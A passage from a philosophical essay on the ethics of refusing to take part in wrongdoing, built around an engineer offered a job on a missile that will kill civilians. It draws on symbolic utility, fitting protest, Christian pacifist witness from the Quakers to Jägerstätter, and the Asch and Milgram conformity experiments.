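An economist might accept everything in the example but deny that it needs a new theory. On this view, the engineer likes refusing and dislikes accepting, just as she might like short commutes. We can add these preferences to the value of the outcomes and calculate as usual.

Nozick replies that what an act stands for depends on the alternatives to it, not just its results. Turning down a well-paid job working on a missile may stand for opposition to the missile, but turning down a miserable job at half one's present salary doesn't stand for much. He also argues that trying to count a person's reasons for an act among its consequences never ends, because counting them changes the act, which changes the reasons for doing it, and the new reasons then have to be counted too.

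The economist could save the usual theory by describing the outcome in more detail, as "the missile exists, and I turned down good money to build it". But if every outcome includes the whole history of the choice that led to it, hardly any two choices have the same outcome, and the theory's general rules for choosing between outcomes become much less informative.

Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defends Nozick by appealing to the foundations of expected utility. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to work out the strength of people's beliefs and desires from the bets they would accept. The method has to start with bets on an "ethically neutral" proposition, one that doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. "The missile will hit a school" is not neutral for the engineer, so her refusal to bet on it wouldn't show that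 she didn't want the winnings.

Cooper argues that symbolic utility resembles Ramsey's non-neutral propositions. Theorists have to recognise such propositions before they can measure expected utility, so symbolic utility is part of what they use to construct expected utility and can't be reduced to it. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea in rational decision theory. On his view, expected utility is an approximation that works well enough when symbolic utility isn't involved.

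If Cooper is right, the engineer's reason to refuse isn't just one more taste among her preferences. But he doesn't show that it is a good reason. Men once risked their lives in duels because backing down would have symbolised dishonour, and the formula would have supported their choice equally well. Nozick accepts that symbolic meanings can be bad, as desires can. His partial test is that many bad ones lose their appeal when people learn where they came from. Suppose the engineer found that she wanted to refuse mainly because her more successful sister worked for the firm. If refusing then no longer seemed to her connected to the civilians, she should give its symbolic meaning less weight.

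The supposed source of a symbol's value also matters. Barron (2001), in *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility*, a doctoral thesis that Cooper supervised, recalls a scene from the film *Quest for Fire*. A prehistoric hunter who has had a terrible time in a valley looks back at it and scrapes turf towards it with his foot, as a dog covers its droppings. His enemies can't see him, and his companions already feel as he does, so this is a clear case of expression without communication. Barron says the value of the act lies in what it evokes in the hunter's mind.

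The feelings that refusing evokes would be a weak basis for refusing a job. If all the value lay in those feelings, the engineer would have no expressive reason to refuse when she felt nothing, and a pill that produced the same feelings would do just as well. Nozick treats an act's effects on how a person sees herself as ordinary causal consequences. The symbolic part comes from the worth of what the act stands for, but that has to be its worth to her. An engineer who cared nothing for the civilians would gain no symbolic utility by standing with them, so the formula would give her no symbolic reason to refuse. Most people would say that she has a reason and is ignoring it.

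### Doing justice to a situation

A kindness merits thanks even from someone who doesn't feel grateful. Philosophers call thanks a fitting response, meaning that the situation merits it, apart from any good it does. If refusing to take part can be a fitting response to a wrong, then the engineer has a reason to refuse regardless of what she cares about.

Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, gives an example of how an act can fit a situation. Before his grandfather's funeral, the funeral director asked whether he and his brothers would carry the coffin or leave it to the staff. They decided to carry it, and he later wondered why. It was the custom, but following custom for its own sake is mere conformity. They knew their mother would want them to, but that raises the question of why she would. They might have been relieving their feelings, or showing other people that they could play their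 part. Bennett thinks these explanations all leave out the most natural one, that carrying the coffin was a way to honour their grandfather.

He admits that calling an act fitting can sound like a refusal to give reasons, so he explains what made this one fit. Carrying the coffin was intimate, and almost the last thing anyone could do for his grandfather. It was the end of a journey on which it seemed right for family to go with him, rather than people they were paying. It was also physically hard, at a time when the brothers were struggling to control themselves, and so was a way of taking responsibility. They wanted to do justice to what they had lost, not to communicate, although the act was "apt for communication", as he puts it, since the mourners could understand it.

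The engineer can explain her refusal in the same way. The firm wants the skill that would bring the missile to the civilians, and by refusing she withholds exactly what would connect her with their deaths. She can give this explanation without mentioning her feelings or her neighbours' opinions, and it would be just as good if nobody heard it. It also suggests why refusing fits better than giving up chocolate until the firm cancels the missile. Giving up chocolate might be a greater sacrifice, but it would be unrelated to what she objects to.

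Even a fitting act can have unwelcome associations. Bennett notes that in his culture only men carry coffins, and that the act gets some of its power from ideas about masculine strength and self-control. He thinks it may be better to adapt this ritual, perhaps by having men and women carry the coffin together, than to invent a fairer one, which can feel arbitrary. Refusers have a similar reason to use a familiar form, such as a resignation letter, even if past heroic resignations have made it seem a little grand.

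Bennett's account has a gap. He explains how an act can do justice to a person's sense of a situation, but that sense may be mistaken. Another of his examples is a jealous woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of her rival. The act captures her jealousy, but the rival may have done nothing to deserve it. For the engineer's refusal to be fitting, she has to be right about the missile as well as sincere. If the buyer wanted it only to shoot down other missiles, her refusal would fit her beliefs but not the facts.

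### Protest without hope

Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, applies the idea of fit to wrongs that people can't stop. Suppose a woman could scratch the face of a much stronger attacker but couldn't end his assault. Most people think she may scratch him. But the usual principles of self-defence permit harming an attacker only if this is an effective and necessary way to prevent the harm he threatens, and the scratch is neither.

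Several philosophers have answered that the victim is successfully defending something else, such as her honour, dignity or moral standing. Flanigan doubts that one may use force to defend these things. People generally think that nobody can lose her dignity or moral standing, so it is unclear what the victim would be protecting. If an attack on her standing counted as a serious harm on top of the physical one, she might also be entitled to kill in response to an assault that would not otherwise justify killing.

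Flanigan's own answer is that the victim is protesting, not defending herself. She is expressing her rejection of what the attacker is doing to her, and this is justified because it is the fitting response. The example is Frederick Douglass, who as a slave fought back against Covey, a "slave breaker" known for beating slaves into submission. Douglass said he meant to resist "come what might". He won the fight, and Covey never harmed him again, but Flanigan thinks he would have been just as right to resist if he had lost.

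On this view, a protest isn't justified by a value that it produces. That is an advantage over treating expression simply as a good to bring about, which would imply that the engineer ought to take the missile job whenever her salary could pay for ten other people to refuse theirs. Taking the job seems a strange way to oppose the missile. Similarly, someone who has received a kindness has to say thank you herself, and can't instead pay ten strangers to thank their own friends.

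A fitting protest must be directed at the people responsible, proportionate to the wrong, and adequate, meaning that it does enough to express rejection of the wrong. Flanigan takes from Anderson the idea that the aim is adequate expression. Thanks, for example, are inadequate when a man mutters "cheers" to the stranger who has pulled his child out of a river. Adequacy changes the argument most, because if any expression of rejection were enough, the victim could say "no" and anything more forceful would be gratuitous. Adequacy therefore sets a minimum for what a protester should do, unlike a necessity rule, which limits how much a defender may do.

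Writing for the Blog of the APA, Flanigan applies this to the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. The Nazis had told its Jewish residents that they would be relocated, but the residents came to realise that the Nazis planned to kill them all. They fought, though they would very probably die even if they did. A view that condemns violence which can't achieve anything implies that they should not have fought, and Flanigan thinks this is clearly wrong. The wrong done to them was so great that only something as forceful as an armed rising could adequately answer it.

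Some of the fighters probably had other reasons, such as a faint hope that a few people might escape. But most of us would not think less of the rising if we learned that none of them had this hope. The example is therefore good evidence that resistance can be justified without any prospect of success. It is weaker evidence about the engineer, because the fighters were resisting their own murder and she would be protesting for other people.

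### Can turning down a job be enough?

The engineer can easily direct her protest correctly and keep it in proportion. If she tells the recruiter that she is refusing because of the sale, she directs her protest at the firm responsible for it. Writing her reasons only in a diary would not do this. Flanigan says that shouting into the void may be cathartic or poetic but is not fitting protest. A letter to the firm that gets lost in the post is still directed at the firm. Her refusal is also hardly excessive if the firm can replace her the same day.

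Adequacy is much harder to establish, because turning down a job looks like a small response to a hundred deaths. The Blog of the APA article lists an official's resignation over an unjust policy as a form of protest, but that official gives up a position and breaks with colleagues, while the engineer may only have to make a phone call. If a worse wrong requires a stronger response, it is also unclear why she should stop at refusing. Flanigan suggests that non-violence is often a more gracious response than a violent attacker merits. By that reasoning, perhaps the engineer ought to wreck the firm's laboratory.

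The difficulty shrinks if we separate two things she has to respond to: the killing and the firm's request that she help with it. A refusal with reasons fully answers the request. If a man asks his neighbour to help him drown a dog, she can fully reject the invitation by saying "No, that's cruel". She doesn't need to shout, and it makes no difference that he could ask someone else. But if she then goes indoors and does nothing more, she hasn't adequately responded to the drowning.

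So the engineer's refusal can be an adequate response to the offer but not to the deaths. Those merit more, such as a public objection or some effort on behalf of the victims, even if she knows it will fail. The refusal still matters, because any adequate protest has to include it. If she took the job and protested loudly every weekend, her protests would be inadequate too, because she would spend the rest of the week giving the firm what it had asked her for.

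### Required, or only permitted?

Flanigan places fitting responses between what people may do and what they must do. Gratitude for a kindness is more than just permissible, but nobody is required to blame every blameworthy person or praise every praiseworthy one. A victim of an assault does nothing wrong if she stays still to avoid further injury. Resisting would be fitting, but she can excuse herself from it because she is the one an inadequate protest would let down.

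The engineer can't excuse herself in this way, because the people she would let down are the civilians. Flanigan accepts that a person who protests on someone else's behalf can fail to do enough, since any duty to protest is then owed to that other person. But such a duty can be outweighed by other moral reasons or by the burden on the protester.

Giving an unfitting response is also worse than leaving out a fitting one. Nobody has to applaud a good speech, but booing it would be insulting. Bennett and his brothers would not have insulted their grandfather by letting the staff carry the coffin, but they would have by sitting at the back telling jokes. A bicycle repairer who hears about the missile and says nothing has only left out a fitting response. If the engineer knows what the missile is for and agrees to build it, she does something closer to booing, because she treats the civilians'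 deaths as no obstacle to a normal working relationship with the firm. Her expressive reason to refuse is therefore stronger than his to speak.

The expressive reason to refuse still falls short of a strict requirement. An act can be justified even if it fits the situation badly, as when a mourner leaves a funeral early to collect a child from school. A strict prohibition on building the missile would need some other basis, such as Cholbi's. On expressive grounds alone, she deserves criticism if she takes the job for a shorter commute, but not if she takes it because she has no other way to feed her children.

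## Pacifist witness: testimony that does not depend on success

If the engineer has only expressive reasons to refuse, needing to feed her family can excuse her from refusing. Several Christian traditions hold their members to a stricter standard, expecting them to refuse to fight no matter what hardship follows, even if refusing does no visible good. These traditions call such refusal witness.

Witness in this sense means living and acting so as to testify to a truth, whether or not the testimony succeeds. Similarly, a woman who saw the defendant at the docks should say so in court even if she expects the jury to acquit him. She may hope the jurors believe her, and she may speak clearly so that they will, but she may not change her story to get a conviction.

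People use a tactic for its results, so they have reason to drop it when it doesn't work. The sociologist Sharon Nepstad, in *Moral Witness and Political Instrumentality in U.S. Peace Movements*, describes the tactical approach as using marches, boycotts and non-cooperation to press politicians to change policy. One of her examples is the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which held mass demonstrations to show American leaders how many people wanted to stop the production and testing of nuclear weapons. If hardly anyone had come, the organisers would have had good reason to try something else. A Quaker who refuses to carry a rifle has no similar reason to give up his refusal if it persuades nobody.

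The same act can be both. To find out which matters more to someone, we can ask what she would do if she were certain she would fail.

### The Quakers and the king

In January 1661 a small group called the Fifth Monarchy Men tried to overthrow Charles II. They expected Jesus to return soon as king of England and wanted to keep the throne free for him. Many people suspected the Quakers of being involved, and according to The Friend's *Protest and peace*, over 4,000 of them were in prison within a few weeks. That month the Quaker leader George Fox and eleven others issued the Quakers' *Declaration from the harmless and innocent people of God*, which they addressed to the king and his council. (It often carries the date 1660, because the English year then began in March.)

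The twelve Quakers rejected all fighting with "outward weapons, for any end or under any pretence whatsoever", and called this their testimony to the whole world. Because Quakers believed that the spirit of Christ guided them directly, others might worry that it would later tell them to take up swords. The twelve replied that the spirit does not change and would never command something it had once forbidden as evil. They hoped for a world without war, but they expected God to bring it about by working in people's hearts.

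The Quakers' refusal did not depend on results, but they did want a result from the declaration itself, since they wrote that its purpose was to have "our innocency cleared". It seems to have helped. According to Friends Journal, a Quaker magazine, the authorities arrested many Quakers but executed none as insurrectionists.

The timing looks suspicious too. According to *Quakers and the English Revolution* (1992), early Quakers were not pacifists and first published their peace principle that same month. Friends Journal points out that many had fought in the civil wars, and that Fox complained when the army forced Quakers out. He even rebuked Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England in the 1650s, for not using his army to overthrow the Pope. The twelve were therefore at least exaggerating when they told the king that they had always sought peace.

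The Quakers' refusal to swear oaths suggests that they didn't adopt pacifism just to protect themselves. Fear may have prompted them to publish their position in a declaration to the king in January 1661, but people who cared only about their safety would have sworn loyalty to him, which was the easiest way to clear themselves. The Quakers told him in the same declaration that Christ had forbidden them to swear oaths as well as to kill, so they would not swear for or against anyone. They went to prison for refusing oaths for years afterwards.

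Friends Journal also argues that this was not an antiwar statement. The Quakers did not ask anyone else to give up fighting, and they accepted that God had appointed governments to punish wrongdoers. On this interpretation, their lives would testify to peace because a Quaker cannot help living harmlessly, not because they meant to convince anyone. That goes slightly too far, because the twelve described their record of harming nobody as "a witness for the convincing of our enemies". They wanted others to believe them, but would have lived the same way even if nobody did.

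By Chrisman and Hubbs's standard, the Quakers were protesting their own persecution but not war, since they asked the king to stop only the persecution. An engineer who followed the Quakers' example would tell the recruiter "I can't build this" and leave the directors to answer for themselves.

### Muste and the draft

By the twentieth century many pacifists wanted to abolish war as well as keep out of it. A. J. Muste, an American minister, led the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian pacifist organisation, from 1940 to 1953. American law at the time let religious objectors do civilian work instead of joining the army, and most pacifists thought young men should accept this. In *Of Holy Disobedience*, Muste (1952) argued that young men should refuse even to register for the draft.

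Part of Muste's argument is about who may decide a Christian's work. He believed that God calls each person to a way of life, which may be as ordinary as farming or raising children. A government that sends a farmer to plant trees for two years because he won't fight claims the right to decide his calling. If the war department can do this, Muste asked, why shouldn't the labour department tell Christians where to work in peacetime? He also thought it absurd for pacifists to accuse the government of a grave sin and then thank it for a concession, because they would be thanking it for sinning less than it might have.

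Muste's point about compulsion matters more for the expressive claim. During the Second World War, American objectors worked in Civilian Public Service, which some pacifists praised as a demonstration of selfless love. Many of the men disagreed, saying that the government had taken them "by the scruff of the neck", that their only other choices were the army or jail, and that it was hypocritical to call their work spontaneous. Volunteering to nurse the sick expresses care for them, but a man who does the same work because the law gives him no better option doesn't show that he cares by being there, even if he does care.

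Muste compared registering for the draft to the pinch of incense that Rome demanded of Christians. He argued that rulers preparing for war want everyone to seem to agree, because the less opposition people can see, the less worthwhile it seems even to think of opposing. But a man who registers as a conscientious objector puts his opposition on an official form, so he hardly seems to agree. Muste replied that the exemption makes conscience look like a private whim, which lawmakers can indulge as long as few people have it. Most Americans may have seen it that way. Still, a neighbour who knew that a young man had claimed the exemption could reasonably take him to be against the war, so registering was at worst ambiguous.

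A stronger argument is that the exemption left out sincere objectors who had no religious basis for their refusal, and who therefore had to choose between the army and prison. Muste asked how a religious man could accept a privilege that the law denied to someone equally conscientious. He compared this to a white objector accepting civilian work while black objectors went to jail. The comparison is fair, and it gives religious objectors a reason to refuse the exemption that has nothing to do with their own purity.

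Muste also retold a story from the writer Kay Boyle's book about occupied Germany. A professor at a university in Hesse twice refused to swear allegiance to Hitler. Her students then persuaded her that the oath committed her to nothing and that she would have more influence as a professor than as an outcast, so she took it. After the war she hung a portrait of the Jewish philosopher Spinoza where Hitler's had been, and admitted that this was perhaps ten years too late.

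The professor and Bonhoeffer, who gave the Hitler salute, both conformed outwardly. Bonhoeffer used his position to work against the regime, but in Boyle's account the professor never found a way to use hers. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it is a useful warning to an engineer who plans to take the missile job and slow the work down from inside. She should know what she will do there, and when, before she accepts.

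Muste did not see witness as an alternative to politics. In a 1941 passage quoted in Daily Quaker's *We Cannot Retire from Political Activity* (2025), he warned pacifists against becoming "quietist and non-political" while they could still influence the nation through democratic channels. In *Of Holy Disobedience* he called individual refusal the core of any practical movement against war. He argued that political leaders ignore pleas for peace because they know that nearly all the people making them will go along when war comes, and that few will risk even their jobs.

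This is a claim about results. As his best evidence for it, Muste reported that the suffering of objectors in the First World War was largely responsible for the fairly liberal provisions for objectors in the Second, because the army didn't want to be bothered with such men again. If he was right, refusing did change something, but the result is awkward for Muste because it was the kind of exemption he was telling young men to reject.

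### "So the country won't change me"

Muste may never have made the best-known statement of his outlook. Connexions' *A. J. Muste* gives the usual version, which it credits to the peace activist Andrea Ayvazian. In this account, Muste stood outside the White House with a candle every night during the Vietnam War. When a reporter asked whether he really thought he would change the country's policies this way, Muste replied, "I'm not doing this to change the country ..."

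The evidence for this story is poor. Connexions cites a sermon, apparently from 2002, 35 years after Muste died. In Give Us This Day's *A.J. Muste*, the vigil takes place outside a nuclear weapons base, and he speaks of the world instead of the country. Waging Nonviolence's *Make February Muste Month* (2012) also uses "world", adds a rainstorm, and says the story "seems apocryphal". None of them names the reporter or gives a date. A nightly vigil also fits poorly with Muste's last two years, much of which he spent building a coalition of antiwar groups and travelling to Saigon and Hanoi.

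The thought is older than the Vietnam War. In January 1950 the pacifist Ammon Hennacy wrote to the tax collector in Phoenix, Arizona, to explain why he was refusing to pay income tax for the seventh time. In the letter, reprinted in his *Autobiography of a Catholic Anarchist*, he conceded that a few people's refusal would not stop a third world war. The question, he wrote, was "Can we keep the world from changing us?" Hennacy and Muste moved in the same circles, so Muste could have picked up the phrase from him, or a later storyteller could have attributed Hennacy's line to Muste, who was more famous.

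The novelist Elie Wiesel told a similar story, which Jewish Virtual Library's *The Just Man* reproduces. A just man preaches in the wicked city of Sodom until nobody listens. When a child asks why he goes on, he says that he once hoped to change people and now shouts so that they will not change him. One of these stories may have influenced another, or several people may have had the same idea. Either way, the saying is weak evidence of what Muste said.

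In *Of Holy Disobedience*, Muste called disobedience a measure of "spiritual self-preservation" when governments were drawing people into permanent war by using their impulse to conform. He wanted to preserve people's capacity to say no, which he thought they would need later and could lose by not using it. Adams had a similar worry about opponents of Nazism who hide every sign of their opposition.

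Self-preservation, though, is a reason based on results, and the refuser is the one who benefits. If Muste had known that he would be the same man whether he stood in the rain or went to bed, he would have had no reason of this kind to go out. The Quakers' reason would still have applied, because they refused to fight as a matter of obedience, not to keep themselves in good moral condition.

### Yoder on controlling history

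The Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder gave the fullest argument for separating obedience from success. In the last chapter of *The Politics of Jesus* (1972), he says that people who think about social ethics usually look for a handle on history, something they can use to move events in the right direction. He argues that they assume they can see how causes lead to effects and manage the process, that they know enough to choose the goal for everyone, and that actions should be judged by how effectively they serve that goal.

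Yoder doubts all three. His alternative comes from the Book of Revelation, whose first readers belonged to a small and sometimes persecuted church. Its author, John, weeps because nobody can open a sealed scroll, which Yoder takes to stand for the meaning of history. Then a lamb that has been killed, representing Christ, proves worthy to open it. Yoder concludes that suffering love, not armies, decides where history is going. For him, Christians' obedience doesn't cause God's victory but is related to it as the crucifixion is to the resurrection, which God brought about and no one at the foot of the cross could have planned.

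Yoder didn't want pacifism to rest on the common argument that non-violent methods work at least as well as violent ones, though he thought they sometimes do. He said that if Christians can reach a good goal only by wrong means, they should be ready to give up the goal.

Yoder's first two doubts are reasonable. Governments have started many wars confident that they would be short. But uncertainty about the future is a reason to forecast carefully, not to stop judging actions by their results. A doctor who can't be sure that a drug will work still has to decide whether to prescribe it. The engineer's case is harder still for Yoder, because the engineer knows what will happen if she refuses.

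The third assumption remains, because Yoder can't defeat it just by pointing out how little people know. A Christian who trusts that God will win in the end can believe that obedience loses nothing that finally matters. Someone without this trust has to accept that if she keeps to the right means, people may die whom the wrong means would have saved, and that nobody will ever make it up to them.

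In 2015 the historian Rachel Waltner Goossen documented that Yoder had sexually abused many women over a long period. Critics disagree about whether this discredits his theology or only the man. The criticism most relevant to this chapter is that praise for patient suffering is dangerous when powerful people recommend it to those they are hurting. Yoder's argument may justify accepting suffering for one's own refusal, but it gives nobody the right to demand patience from a victim.

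### Franz Jägerstätter

Franz Jägerstätter was a farmer in the Austrian village of St. Radegund, where he also looked after the church. In 1938 he voted against Austria's union with Nazi Germany. He trained as a soldier in 1940 and 1941 and came home convinced that he could not fight in Hitler's war. He had a wife and three small daughters. Neighbours and priests tried to change his mind, and the bishop of Linz told him he was responsible for his family, not for the government's decisions. People also told him his refusal would change nothing, and he had no reason to doubt them.

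The army called him up again in February 1943. On 1 March he reported to the barracks at Enns and said that he would not fight. He offered to serve as a medical orderly, but the army refused. A military court in Berlin sentenced him to death on 6 July for undermining military morale. The Nazis beheaded him at Brandenburg on 9 August, when he was 36.

Jägerstätter comes about as close as any real person to the engineer's imaginary case. Germany had millions of soldiers, so his absence made no difference to the war, and he had almost no audience. In prison, a chaplain told him about Franz Reinisch, an Austrian priest whom the Nazis had executed a year earlier for refusing the military oath. The news comforted Jägerstätter greatly, but he had already made up his mind.

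Jägerstätter's offer to work as an orderly also shows that witnesses can disagree about what they are witnessing against. He objected to fighting for the Nazi state but was willing to care for its wounded. Muste would have seen an orderly as part of the war machine. Asking what each position expresses does not obviously settle the disagreement, because both men were clearly expressing opposition to something evil.

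His family suffered for his decision. His wife Franziska at first asked him to reconsider, then stood by him. She raised the children alone among neighbours who often blamed him, and for years the authorities denied her a war widow's pension. A critic could reasonably say that his duty to the four people he could help outweighed his duty to refuse to fight in a war he couldn't stop. Franziska's support matters, but the daughters were too young to consent. His admirers have to hold either that he was absolutely forbidden to fight, as he believed, or that a father may sometimes let his children bear some of the consequences of his convictions.

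The American sociologist Gordon Zahn published a book about Jägerstätter in 1964, and the Catholic Church beatified him in 2007. These events made his refusal famous, but they can't be what made it worth doing. If Zahn had never heard of him, a few villagers would have remembered him as an obstinate farmer, though he would have done exactly the same thing.

### Refusing to take shelter

From 1955, cities across the United States held yearly civil defence drills in which everyone was supposed to take cover from an imaginary nuclear attack. In New York State, a person who refused could get up to a year in jail and a $500 fine. When the sirens sounded on 15 June 1955, a group of pacifists sat on benches in the park outside New York's City Hall. They included Muste, Hennacy and Dorothy Day, co-founder of the Catholic Worker movement. The police arrested fewer than thirty people.

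The protesters thought that hiding in a subway station was no defence against a hydrogen bomb, and that the drills taught people to accept nuclear war as survivable. Day also described sitting in the park as penance for her country's use of the atomic bomb on Japan. Penance doesn't depend on results, because its purpose is not to reduce the number of dead.

For the next few years the protest stayed small. Day and others came back, refused again and in some years went to jail. In 1959 two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, separately refused to take shelter. They later met and recruited other parents for the 1960 drill. On 3 May 1960 about 500 people stood in the park during the drill, many of them with children and toys. The police could not arrest them all and took away only about two dozen. In 1961 more than 2,000 people came, and there was no drill in 1962.

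| | People refusing at City Hall Park | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | A few dozen | Police arrested nearly all of them |
| 1960 | About 500 | Police arrested a small minority |
| 1961 | Over 2,000 | The last of the yearly drills |

The end of the drills does not show that the witnesses of 1955 were right. They could not have known it would happen, and if success is what justified them, Jägerstätter was wrong. It is also unclear how much they contributed to it. By 1961 missiles were replacing bombers and would leave far less time to reach a shelter, so officials had their own reasons to give up the drills. The mothers, unlike Day, planned for numbers and for sympathetic newspaper photographs, as tactical campaigners would. Whether they would have had anything to build on without the earlier refusals depends on how much examples influence other people.

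The two approaches evidently worked well together in that park. Day thought her refusal was worthwhile even without a crowd, so she was still there when the crowd arrived. A purely tactical campaigner might reasonably have given up after three years of arrests and no progress.

### Niebuhr's objection

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had been a pacifist before he became pacifism's most influential Christian critic. In *Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist* (1940), he distinguished two kinds of pacifism and respected one of them, which he found in medieval ascetics and the early Mennonites. They tried to live by Jesus's law of love without claiming that a government could do the same, and they gave up responsibility for political justice. Niebuhr thought their example reminded other Christians that the compromises of politics, however necessary, fall short of love.

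Niebuhr accepted pacifism as a form of witness but rejected it as a policy. He argued that modern pacifists told governments that love or non-violence would restrain aggressors if only people tried it, and that they could believe this only because they had stopped taking sin seriously. Because human beings are selfish, and groups of them more so, he thought justice requires some people to use force against others. In his view, a country that followed the pacifists' advice in 1940 would have surrendered to Hitler.

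This is a serious problem for Muste, who said that refusal was both obedience to God and the start of a practical movement. It is less serious for the Quakers of 1661, who left the use of force to the king. Yoder also rejected Niebuhr's bargain, although he made no promises about results. His book mainly argues that Jesus taught a way of living together, including how to deal with enemies, money and power, and that living this way is already political. Churches that do so offer the world an example of a different society, whether or not any government copies it.

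The theologian James McClendon, who belonged to the same broad tradition as Yoder, replied to Niebuhr along similar lines. In Adams's summary of the dispute, McClendon believed that the Kingdom of God has already partly arrived, so Christians can begin to live by its rules now. He said Niebuhr overlooked how far the Holy Spirit can change people and, by overemphasising sin, had produced "a strategy for (discriminately) sinful living in an (indiscriminately) sinful world".

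So they disagree partly about a matter of fact, which is how much better people can become. Adams thinks Niebuhr underrated people's capacity to improve, but he leans towards Niebuhr's side. Even the best Christian communities have fallen into pride and done great harm, which makes it hard to believe that the church differs from the world as much as McClendon needs it to. Yoder's own conduct, and the slowness of Mennonite institutions to stop him, support Adams's point.

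Adams notices that secular philosophers divide in a similar way. John Rawls worked out his principles of justice for a society in which nearly everyone complies with them, and left the question of how to respond to widespread injustice for later. That approach makes sense if such a society is achievable. Utilitarians, by contrast, advise each person on what to do given how others will actually behave, however badly.

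Niebuhr's objection mostly doesn't apply to the engineer. She is refusing to help sell a missile to a buyer who will use it on civilians, not proposing that her country disarm, and Niebuhr could have refused the same job. The objection would apply if she opposed all weapons and said that everyone else should too. She would then owe people an answer about who will protect them, and saying that she is only bearing witness would not answer that question.

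### Witness without God

Some of what supports these refusals is available only to believers. The Quakers could promise never to fight because they thought an unchanging spirit had told them not to. Yoder didn't need to control the results because he trusted God with them. Jägerstätter believed he had an audience even in a cell, because God saw what he did. A refuser who doesn't share these beliefs lacks the confidence they give, and she will probably find it harder to keep going.

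The idea of acting without regard to success also appears outside Christianity. Adams discusses the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture that tells people to act while renouncing the "fruits" of their actions, and to offer whatever they do as a sacrifice to God. He compares it to the Heidelberg Catechism, a Protestant text of 1563, which says that Christians whom God has already saved should still do good works, mainly out of gratitude. Both texts base the reason for acting on a relationship to God rather than on results, so an atheist can't simply adopt either. But on Anderson's theory, an atheist's concern for other people can also give her a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on results.

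The engineer can also make a habit of not reconsidering her refusal whenever somebody reminds her that she is replaceable. If her reason for refusing never depended on stopping the missile, her inability to stop it doesn't weaken that reason. But she should stay open to new information about the buyer, since her refusal is fitting only if she is right about what the missile is for.

Muste's complaint about the draft law is evidence that people can refuse without religion. The men whom the law classed as non-religious objectors could not claim an exemption, and many of them did not believe in a God who would vindicate them, but some still went to prison for refusing.

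## What onlookers take from a refusal

The few pacifists who first refused to take shelter in City Hall Park may have encouraged the crowds that came later, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Psychologists have tested similar questions in the laboratory by having someone refuse in front of other people and recording how the onlookers react.

These experiments measure only effects, so they can't show that a refusal with no effects has value. But if the engineer wants her refusal to reach other people, the experiments can help her judge who is likely to listen and what would make her more convincing.

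### A partner in disagreement

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked male students in groups of seven to nine to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who felt no pressure from a group got it wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But all except one of the students in each group were secretly working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that 123 students who faced such a majority went along with its wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never did.

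When Asch gave each student a partner who answered truthfully, the students made a quarter as many errors. They generally felt warmly towards the partner and said he inspired confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had stood firm.

The partner didn't have to be right. In another version, one member of the group always chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice. The students' errors fell to 9 per cent, so a dissenter can help people just by showing that the group isn't unanimous. If the engineer said she was refusing because of a bad dream, a colleague with better reasons to object might still find it easier to speak up.

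Asch also tested what happens when people lose a partner who answers truthfully against the majority. While they had such a partner, for six rounds, 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. In a later version, the partner left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less than when he had switched sides. An engineer who resigns from a missile project may therefore do more for her colleagues' courage than one who objects for a year and then starts defending the project.

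FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two successful attempts to repeat Asch's basic result. One of them, Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023), found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when participants could earn money for correct answers. People conformed 38 per cent of the time on questions about political opinions. All 210 participants faced a unanimous group, so the study doesn't confirm the effect of a partner. Its payments also rewarded people for breaking with the group, whereas the missile firm pays its staff for going along.

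A bigger difference is that Asch's students could see the right answer. The partner made it easier for them to say what they already believed. The engineer's refusal might similarly embolden a colleague who has private doubts about the missile, but Asch's results give no reason to expect it to create doubts in anyone else.

### Two refusals in Milgram's laboratory

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 are closer to the engineer's case because they seemed to involve harming someone. A volunteer acted as a "teacher" and believed he was giving electric shocks to a "learner" in the next room, who was really an actor. The supposed shocks grew stronger with each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. When the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

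In one version the volunteer worked alongside two other teachers, both actors. One quit at 150 volts, when the learner protested, and sat down elsewhere in the room. The other quit at 210 volts, saying that he wouldn't shock the man against his will. The experimenter then told the volunteer to carry on alone. According to Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, only 4 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 in the basic version without the other teachers. (Many accounts give the basic rate as 65 per cent, which would be 26 people.)

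The groups were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers, and found that the example of defiant peers was one of eight factors that affected obedience. As in Asch's experiments, the peers probably didn't have to change anyone's mind. In a version where volunteers chose the voltage themselves, only 1 of 40 went up to the maximum. Most people evidently didn't want to give the strongest shocks but found it hard to defy the experimenter.

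Milgram suggested several reasons why the peers had so much influence. Some volunteers may not have thought of refusing, and one who stopped said that the other two had given him the idea. Volunteers also saw that nothing bad happened to the men who quit. Those men stayed in the room, so anyone who continued had to do so in front of them. Yet most of the volunteers who stopped denied that the others' example had been decisive, much as Asch's students had. So the engineer may have influenced people even if nobody says she did.

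She would be refusing in less favourable conditions, though. If she turns down the job by phone, the firm's staff may never hear about it. If they do, they will see that she lost a large salary, which makes refusing look expensive. They also work far from the missile's victims. When Milgram's volunteers only read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. People who contribute to harm from a distance may feel little reluctance of their own, so another person's refusal may have little effect on them.

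A later experiment found a much weaker effect. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's work, in which he stopped everyone at 150 volts to spare them distress. Of the 40 volunteers who worked alone, 70 per cent were ready to go past that point, compared with 63 per cent of the 30 who first watched another teacher refuse. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

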